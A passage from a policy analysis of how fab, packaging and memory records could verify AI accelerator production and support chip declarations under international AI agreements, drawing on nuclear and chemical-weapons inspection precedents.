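Drawing up a balance every quarter would help only if the errors were independent. With 500,000 accelerators a quarter and an independent error of 1 per cent each time, the errors would partly cancel, and the smallest detectable loss over the year would fall from 66,000 accelerators to about 33,000. It would stay at 66,000 if the same mistaken yield affected all four quarters. Yield errors are probably closer to this second case, because a company is likely to use the same test and definition of a good die all year.

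### Where to take the authoritative count

Auditors can count finished accelerators by serial number, much as nuclear inspectors count sealed fuel assemblies and read the numbers on them. This is simpler than accounting for a tank of plutonium solution, which inspectors have to weigh and sample. If a packager lists 2 million different serial numbers, the only errors are missed scans and duplicate entries, which an auditor can trace one at a time.

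A government should take its authoritative count after packaging and final test, when each accelerator is complete and has its own number. For chips made in Arizona, this means relying on records from Taiwan until the United States has packaging lines.

Fab records would still be needed to check the packager's list. A packager could divert accelerators before giving them serial numbers, and its list would still look complete. The fab's wafer count limits how many accelerators could have been made, so it shows whether the list is plausible.

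Wafers and dies are also items that someone can count, and the large errors appear only when a yield estimate replaces the count. The 10,000 wafers in the worked example hold 620,000 dies, and each of them has to be somewhere:

dies on finished wafers = dies packaged + dies in storage + rejected dies

The best place to hide good dies is among the rejects. The example has 217,000 rejected dies, which nobody would normally expect to see again. Suppose the company labels a tenth of its good dies as faulty. It then has 40,300 undeclared working dies, enough for about 19,000 accelerators, and its reported yield falls from 65 to 58.5 per cent. Officials would have no reason to question that yield for such a large chip.

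To prevent this, a rule could make companies keep their rejected dies for a while, or destroy them in front of a witness. Inspectors could then retest a sample. The report also needs a separate line for dies in storage, because otherwise a die bank as large as Huawei's would look the same as a diversion.

### Checking one company's records against another's

A company can make its own records agree with one another, but it has much less control over what its suppliers and customers write down. Several other records could confirm or contradict a fab's report:

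| Record | Who holds it | What it could expose | How hard it is to reconcile with a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wafer purchases | Wafer suppliers | Wafers left out of the total | Easy, if the fab reports AI wafers as another product |
| Photomask orders | Mask makers, often the foundry itself | A design left out of the report | Easy, if the fab lists the design but understates its volume |
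| Lithography tool logs | The fab | Wafers reported under the wrong design | Hard, if inspectors can trust the logs |
| HBM deliveries | Memory makers | More packages than the report allows | Hard, unless the buyer has a stockpile |
| Packaging intake | The packager | Wafers or dies the fab left out | Hard, if the packager is a separate company |
| Company accounts | The fab, its customers and their auditors | Large sales left out of the report | Hard for large amounts, easy for small ones |
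| Power use | Electricity companies | A hidden fab or data centre | Easy, if only the product is false |

Suppose a fab makes 20,000 wafers a month, including 4,000 AI wafers, but reports 2,000 of those AI wafers as phone chips. Its purchases of blank wafers match its report, because the total is correct. Its electricity bill looks normal, because a fab uses about the same power for either product. Its mask orders also look right, because it has declared the AI chip's design.

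The lithography logs would show the difference, because the AI masks would appear on 4,000 wafers. If the design needed 60 masks, the fab would have to change 120,000 entries every month to hide 2,000 of those wafers, and keep the changes consistent with the rest of its log. The fab controls the log, so it could probably do this with software. The check is much better if inspectors can copy the data directly from the machines, or if the fab has already committed to the log cryptographically.

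Memory deliveries are harder for the fab to falsify, because other companies record them, often in another country. The 2,000 hidden wafers would go into about 40,000 packages. At eight stacks of HBM per package, the packager would need more than 320,000 extra stacks a month, which would appear in the memory makers' sales records.

A stockpile can weaken this check for a year or more. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million HBM stacks from abroad, enough for 1.6 million Huawei Ascend 910Cs. Samsung sent 7 million of these stacks in the month between Washington's announcement of new controls and when it began enforcing them. Some more memory reached China attached to nonworking chips, apparently so that the buyer could remove it. Total deliveries therefore limit how many accelerators a country can have made, but don't show when it made them. They also don't cover AI chips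 that use ordinary graphics memory.

Packaging intake is probably the most direct check on a fab, because the packager has to log the wafers it receives. The check is weaker when TSMC does both jobs, as it does for most accelerators. Officials could also compare reported output with the capacity of the packaging lines. When the lines are full, there is little room for hidden production. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers used 99 per cent of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025 and 84 per cent in the fourth. With total capacity at about 66,000 packaging wafers a month, the remaining 16 per cent would have been enough for around 400,000 accelerators like the one in the example that quarter. Other designers used some of that capacity, but nobody outside TSMC knows exactly how much.

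Company accounts are useful because auditors and tax authorities also examine them. Epoch AI used the write-down and the cost of making each chip to estimate how many H20s were stranded, and its estimate matched independent reports. But accounts are too coarse to expose a modest diversion. The smallest quarterly gap between Epoch AI's and SemiAnalysis's estimates of TSMC's 3-nanometre output was 15,000 wafers, enough for 285,000 accelerators at 19 per wafer. Accounts would not have exposed the Sophgo order either, because TSMC really did sell the wafers to Sophgo.

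Power use becomes a more useful check once the chips are running. The 66,000 accelerators that a government might not notice were missing would draw about 66 megawatts, before counting cooling and other equipment. An electricity company would notice a new customer of that size, though it might not know what the customer was doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests putting power meters and other sensors inside declared data centres to check whether the chips are doing what their owner says. It would combine this with five other largely independent approaches so that a failure in one does not defeat the others.

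The chances of a false production report passing each of several checks can be multiplied together only if the checks are independent. If a false report has a 30 per cent chance of passing each of three independent checks, it has a 2.7 per cent chance of passing them all. If all three rely on the same fab's log, the chance could still be 30 per cent.

Agreement between two methods can also be partly luck. ChinaTalk published two estimates of the compute available to Chinese companies, one based on supply and the other on demand, and both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This is encouraging, but the supply estimate has a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, so the agreement doesn't rule out an error of a million or more.

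### How many records to audit

Auditors don't need to read every record to have a good chance of finding a false one. If a share *f* of the records is false and an auditor checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 5 per cent of the records are false, 59 audits are enough for a 95 per cent chance:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

For a large set of records, the number of audits does not depend on how many records there are. It depends heavily on how rare the false ones are:

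| False records | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A fab that finishes 20,000 wafers a month produces about 2,400 lots of 25 each quarter. If they all carried AI dies and 5 per cent of the records were false, the false lots would hold 3,000 wafers, enough for about 57,000 accelerators. Checking 59 lots would probably expose a scheme of that size. If only 1 per cent were false, the scheme would involve about 11,000 accelerators, and the auditor would have to check roughly one lot in eight. (That is slightly fewer than 299 lots, because the auditor would not check the same lot twice.)

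The formula assumes that the auditor always recognises false records. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the chance of success with 59 audits falls from 95 to about 78 per cent, and it takes 119 audits to get back to 95. For some kinds of false record, no number of audits is enough. For example, an auditor who compared TSMC's shipping records with its customer orders would have found Sophgo's name on both. To find the problem, the auditor would have had to visit Sophgo and ask to see the products that contained the dies.

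Auditors can get more from the same number of checks by choosing lots where a false entry would be most useful, such as those marked as scrap. If 5 per cent of the fab's lots are scrap, that is only about 120 lots each quarter, and an auditor could check them all.

Auditors who sample from the log can't find a wafer lot that the fab never entered. To find one, they have to start with the wafers. They could pick carriers at random on the factory floor or in the packager's storeroom, read the numbers on the wafers, and look for those numbers in the records the fab has already filed.

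## Using fab records in declarations under an international agreement

A government that audits its own fabs can punish a company for lying. Under an international agreement, the government itself may have a reason to lie, and it can order a fab to help. Foreign inspectors therefore need evidence that the declaring state does not control. In most proposals for AI agreements, inspectors would look for this evidence along the chip supply chain.

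### What the proposals ask of fabs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an international directory of who owns each AI chip. A consortium of governments would count output at the leading fabs, perhaps with cameras on the key machines, and then follow the wafers and dies until each finished chip reached its owner. If a wafer disappeared on the way, whoever held it last would be responsible. Owners would report when they resold or damaged a chip, and inspectors would ask to see chips chosen at random. The scheme depends on the production count, because nobody can tell from a directory alone which chips it omits.

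Baker's appendix describes a hypothetical agreement under which states declare their AI chips and the machines that make them, and considers how a state could cheat. A fab could understate its output, so Baker suggests meters on the machines, checks on what the fab buys and monitors at the gate. The fab could also install extra machines, which inspectors might find by comparing the building with its declared layout. To catch a state that built a whole fab in secret, the other parties would need satellites, equipment makers' sales records and the right to inspect at short notice. Baker offers this to show that arms-control methods could be adapted to chips, and does not recommend it as policy.

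Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, would have inspectors estimate the most a fab could make from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. Suppose, for illustration, that an extreme ultraviolet machine exposes 150 wafers an hour and runs 80 per cent of the time, and that each wafer has to go through it 20 times:

150 × 24 × 30 × 0.8 ÷ 20 ≈ 4,300 wafers a month

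The accelerator in the earlier worked example yields about 44 H100-equivalents per wafer, so one machine could support up to 190,000 H100-equivalents a month. Machines of this size are easy to count, but this upper limit is loose because most leading-edge wafers carry other chips. Wasil and colleagues also propose taking chips from the production line, some of them half-finished, to check for any security features the agreement required. They mention reviewing records when they describe inspections of chemical plants, but they don't include it in the steps they propose for fabs.

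Scher and Thiergart want states to register their key production facilities and accept continuous monitoring there. They count fewer than 20 plants that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of proposals, the 2025 report by Baker, Kulp and colleagues includes production tracking and a register of chip locations, but no fab inspections.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed legal text. Its draft treaty aims to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned the largest training runs and kept every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. A cluster would also count if it had more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16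 H100s, so ten H200s would be enough. Each party would file a register of its clusters within 120 days, giving the type, number and location of the chips, and update it at least every 90 days.

Monitoring of new chips would begin at the fabs that make the logic dies and memory, and continue until a data centre installed the chips. A plant that the coalition could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition's council could also cap annual production, and wafer records would probably be most useful for enforcing that cap. A cap of 5 million H100-equivalents, for instance, would allow about 114,000 wafers of the accelerator in the worked example. If fabs started more, inspectors would have months of warning.

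The draft leaves the methods of monitoring fabs to a future annex. None of these proposals seems to specify which wafer records a fab should hand over.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

A declaration is incorrect if a listed plant made more than the state reported. It is incomplete if it omits a plant or a stock of chips. The IAEA's record with nuclear inspections suggests that completeness is much harder to check than correctness.

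The IAEA's basic agreements are meant to verify the plants and materials that a state declares. Baker found no case in about fifty years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under such an agreement. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued nuclear weapons by building secret facilities while basic agreements were in force, and inspectors did not find those facilities through the inspections.

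The good record at declared plants may partly explain the bad record elsewhere. A state that expects inspectors at its declared reactor has a reason to build another one where they don't go. Monitoring declared fabs closely, without other checks, could similarly shift cheating to undeclared fabs.

After Iraq came close to making a bomb, governments negotiated a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit many more places. Baker knows of no major failure under it, but it has rarely been tested. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while the protocol applied, and inspectors detected undeclared activities there. Even with the extra access, the IAEA relies heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies and takes a long time to establish that a state is hiding nothing. For 2021, the agency was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states that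 had both the protocol and the earlier agreement.

Checking that a declaration is complete should be easier for leading-edge fabs than for nuclear plants. A secret fab would need extreme ultraviolet machines, and ASML knows where it has sent them. Koopmanschap and Barten seem right that nobody could hide such a fab today.

Older equipment is a bigger problem, because Chinese fabs make dies for Huawei's Ascend accelerators with an earlier generation of lithography machines, which many more plants own. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect covert fabs to become feasible if violating the agreement comes to require fewer or simpler chips. For now, the more likely gap is a well-known fab that claims to make only phone or car chips but also runs some AI wafers. A declaration should therefore list every plant that could make AI chips, including those that report making none. Scher and colleagues'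 definition of an advanced chip, which covers processes of 28 nanometres and below, would be a reasonable starting point for that list.

### The chips that already exist

Even a perfect declaration of new production would leave out the chips made before the agreement. If sales grow as fast in 2026 as earlier sections assumed, companies will have sold roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

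Old production records could help reconstruct this stock. Together, the fab's and packager's logs would show how many accelerators of each type could exist. Scher and colleagues propose tracing the chips through several years of sales records from designers, distributors and server makers, with foreign inspectors checking samples. Because a different company keeps the fab logs, they would be a useful check on those sales records.

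The logs would not have to go back very far. If sales had always grown 2.5 times a year, chips more than five years old would make up about 1 per cent of all compute ever sold. One per cent of 50 million H100-equivalents is still 500,000, which would be a worrying amount to lose track of. American export rules require companies to keep export records for five years, so many of the sales records should survive, but fabs may delete detailed lot logs sooner. Governments that think they may one day want an agreement could order their fabs to preserve the logs now, at little cost.

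Explaining a difference between the number of chips made and the number declared would be harder. Suppose fabs and packagers made 10 million accelerators of one type, and all the parties' registers add up to 9.7 million. The missing 300,000 might be broken, in a country outside the agreement or in a secret data centre. The draft treaty counts a broken chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction. That would prevent broken chips from causing new gaps, but companies have already thrown chips away without a certificate. A gap of 3 per cent might therefore have an innocent explanation, but it could also hide 30 clusters of 10,000 chips.

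Inspectors can sometimes catch a false opening inventory. When the IAEA first inspected North Korea, it found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared, although the discovery did not stop North Korea from eventually building a bomb. The equivalent for chips would be finding an accelerator whose serial number was missing from every register. Inspectors could also check one country's declaration against another's records. TSMC's logs should include the nearly 3 million dies that ended up with Huawei, whether or not China declared them.

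Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters. Officials would monitor those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. The rest would take about two years. This timetable may be realistic for companies that cooperate, but it looks optimistic for a state that has prepared to hide some of its chips.

### Whether tracking still works when small clusters matter

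Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: making sure that monitored chips obey the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They argue that as the compute needed for a violation falls, hidden sites become too small to find, but new chips remain trackable because officials follow each one from the fab.

The argument about hidden sites is fairly convincing. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a shipping container. In a test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on this one analysis, that intelligence agencies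 may do better, and that deliberate concealment could hide even larger sites.

Distributed training makes small sites more important, because it lets separate data centres work on the same model. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 sites, each with 5,000 H100s, doing the work of one site with 100,000. They think a state determined to break an agreement would accept a 30 per cent cost increase to split training this way.

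The claim about new chips depends on how officials count them. An estimate from wafers and yields becomes less useful as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. In the previous section's example, a 1 per cent error could hide the loss of about 150,000 H100-equivalents. That error might be acceptable if a violation required a million H100s, but not if it required 10,000. A list of serial numbers avoids this problem.

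But the list starts only at the end of packaging, and a state would not have to divert many wafers before then. One lot of 25 wafers is enough for about 1,100 H100-equivalents, so nine lots could fill a cluster near the limit of what satellites can detect. The draft treaty's limit is 16 H100-equivalents, and one wafer could supply nearly three clusters of that size.

Small losses in transit also matter more as production grows. With the 33 million H100-equivalents estimated earlier for 2026, combined losses between the fab and the data centre would have to stay below 0.03 per cent to keep the year's total under 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that diverting enough chips becomes easier as the threshold falls, but they see no definite size at which tracking fails. That may be true in principle, but in practice a threshold one-tenth as high requires records ten times as accurate, and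 their analysis does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's work.

### Better algorithms and the value of a compute count

The threshold falls mainly because algorithms improve, which raises a serious objection to counting compute at all. By the time states have an accurate account of their chips, a dangerous project might need so few chips that the account no longer matters.

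Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. The estimate dates from 2024, and progress may well be faster now that AI does more of the research. At a factor of three, a project that needs 100,000 H100s today would need 10,000 in about two years and 16 in about eight. At a factor of ten, the requirement would fall to 10,000 in one year and to 16 in just under four.

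One reply is that better algorithms help everyone who has them, so whoever has the most compute will usually still have the most capable AI. Scher and Thiergart call this the performance effect. An agreement concerned with the leading developers could therefore keep focusing on large holdings of compute. The effect is much less reassuring if the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because reaching that ability takes less compute every year, whoever is in the lead.

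Scher and colleagues would let officials lower the thresholds as algorithms improved, and would also restrict research into better training methods. These restrictions would slow the fall in thresholds, but inspectors could not use wafer records to enforce the research limits and would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and similar methods.

An inventory of chips also remains useful after a threshold changes. If the registers list every chip, officials can apply a lower threshold to the same lists. The draft treaty's registers would list only chips in clusters above the threshold, so it would be better to record all data-centre accelerators from the start. Compute also limits how many copies of an AI system a country can run at once, and other governments may want to know that number even if training comes to need little compute.

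The objection is strongest for old, hidden chips. In an ordinary compute account, the opening inventory matters less each year. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, 10,000 H100s hidden at the start could do as much after two years as 90,000 could have done initially, provided the chips still worked and their owner had the new methods. The opening inventory may therefore deserve more effort than the fab reports, even though the fab reports would be more accurate.

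### What a workable declaration would contain

The closest industrial precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. It covers private factories that mostly make harmless products and whose owners want to protect their secrets. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects the factories. The convention sorts the most relevant chemicals into three schedules according to their danger and commercial use, and requires different details for each schedule.

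Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses. If a plant site handles more than a set quantity of one, the state declares exactly how much the site makes, processes and consumes each year. Industry makes many Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk, so the state can report each site's production of them as a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. Declarations about the past year are due within 90 days of its end. A state's first declaration of Schedule 2 sites covers the previous three years, so inspectors can compare later figures with earlier ones.

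Companies report to a national authority, which files the declaration for every plant on the state's territory, including foreign-owned ones. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security collects the chemical industry's reports, so it already has experience with treaty declarations. It also receives foundries' export reports.

A chip declaration could treat AI wafers like Schedule 2 chemicals and other advanced wafers like Schedule 3. AI wafers would need exact figures because a range as wide as the convention's, such as "1,000 to 10,000 wafers", could mean anything from 44,000 to 440,000 H100-equivalents. For phone chips, a range would be enough to show roughly how busy the fab was.

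| Field | Form | How inspectors could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Location, owner and processes of each fab | Exact | Visits; satellite images |
| Lithography machines | Exact, with serial numbers | Count on site; manufacturers' sales records |
| AI wafers started, scrapped and finished, by product | Exact | Lot records; sampled wafers |
| All other advanced wafers, by process | Range | Machine logs |
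| Good dies and dies in storage | Exact, but kept at the plant | Test records; count of the storeroom |
| AI wafers shipped and received | Exact, with lot numbers | The other party's declaration |
| Finished accelerators, from packagers | Exact, with serial numbers | Sampled chips in data centres |

States should file declarations every quarter, because the convention's annual timetable would be too slow for chips. Suppose a fab's output grew by a factor of 2.5 each year. If declarations arrived 90 days after the end of each year, the latest one would cover only about a third of the fab's cumulative output just before the next arrived. If they arrived a month after the end of each quarter, the latest one would always cover at least about 74 per cent.

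The convention's confidentiality rules would suit chipmakers reasonably well. A state can mark its information as confidential, and the OPCW then limits who may see it. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the organisation. A special commission can consider disputes over leaks. However, the OPCW is not liable if a member of staff breaks the rules, which companies such as TSMC might find hard to accept. The nuclear record is encouraging, as Baker quotes an IAEA report that found no substantiated leak of the agency's inspection data since 1970. A fab could also keep its lot records on site and give inspectors a cryptographic commitment to them.

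Incomplete declarations have also been a problem under the chemical convention. Syria joined in 2013, and inspectors spent years questioning gaps in its declaration, which it amended repeatedly. Any member can request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. A similar right in an AI agreement would be a weak safeguard against a hidden fab or data centre if states were as reluctant to use it.

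### Inspectors at the fab

Inspectors would probably spend most of their time comparing the declaration with lot records, machine logs and the packager's receipts. They would also need to see wafers before the fab shipped them. The IAEA requires some nuclear plants to declare certain materials when they arrive and hold them for a set period, during which inspectors may turn up at random. A fab could similarly declare each finished AI lot and hold it for two days before shipping. Production takes months, so the delay would hardly matter, and an inspector who arrived unannounced would know exactly which boxes should be in the storeroom.

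The inspector could then choose a box and check that its wafers matched the declared product. The size of the dies and the circuitry that connects them to HBM would show much about whether the wafers match. A full comparison would require images of the layout, which would be valuable to rival designers, so the fab could make the comparison on its own equipment while the inspector watched. The inspector could test the equipment by slipping in a few wafers of a different type.

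Monitoring at the gate is less promising for wafers than it was for missiles. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors could monitor the gates of designated missile plants for up to 13 years, weighing and sometimes X-raying any vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile. One person can carry a box of 25 wafers, so monitors at a fab would have to check every parcel. New START, a later treaty between the United States and Russia, left out this kind of monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. At a fab, gate monitoring might work better for incoming goods, since an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine fills dozens of freight containers and would be hard to deliver unnoticed.

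The number of inspections would be manageable. Monthly visits to 20 fabs would total 240 a year, while the IAEA carries out about 2,900 inspections a year. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022. Inspecting data centres would take far more work because there are many more of them.

### Who would carry the burden

If the agreement followed the Chemical Weapons Convention, each state would declare the foreign-owned fabs on its territory. The United States would declare TSMC's Arizona plant, and Japan would declare TSMC's plants there. China would declare the older TSMC fab in Nanjing, and TSMC might not want Chinese officials to handle its yield data. The agreement could let foreign-owned plants send their most sensitive figures directly to the inspectors, while the host state declared the totals and remained responsible for them.

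Taiwan would have by far the most to declare from its fabs, but it might not be able to sign the agreement because China would object to treating it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. The draft treaty would need something similar because it presumes that members will not sell chipmaking equipment to non-members, and TSMC could not expand without that equipment.

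Even with a legal arrangement, Taiwan would have its main reason to object. It would be opening its most important industry to an organisation that China partly controlled. In the draft, the United States and China are the first members of the council that oversees the inspectors, and each can veto the technical body's decisions.

China would have less output to declare but would take a different risk, because Washington could use exact wafer counts and yields from SMIC to judge how well American export controls were working and where to tighten them. China might reasonably ask for some of those controls to be lifted in return. South Korea's burden would fall mainly on SK Hynix and Samsung, because the draft treaty covers HBM as well as logic chips. Inspectors would use Korean memory records largely to check accelerators that TSMC packages in Taiwan.

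By the earlier estimate, American fabs make only about 4 per cent of the AI compute added in the United States, so an agreement limited to fabs would require little of the country with the most AI chips. States without nuclear weapons had a similar complaint in nuclear negotiations, fearing that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. Baker reports that the nuclear-armed states eased this fear by accepting inspections at their own commercial plants. The equivalent for the United States would be to open its data centres to inspection.

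### Diplomacy in 2026

Governments do not yet seem to be discussing such declarations. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. These public accounts do not mention declaring chips or compute.

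Modest exchanges of data could still come before any formal limits. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China begin by tracking chips and making limited declarations of the results, and later exchange confidential information each year about their most important AI systems, including the location and capacity of the data centres. Baker points out that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, so a voluntary report from a few fabs might be a useful start even if nobody could fully verify it.

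The Prime Minister's Office says Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Compute declarations are not on that list, though they could fit under disclosure or independent checks. Britain plans to pursue the compact in 2027 through its presidency of the G20, which includes the United States, China, South Korea and Japan but not Taiwan.
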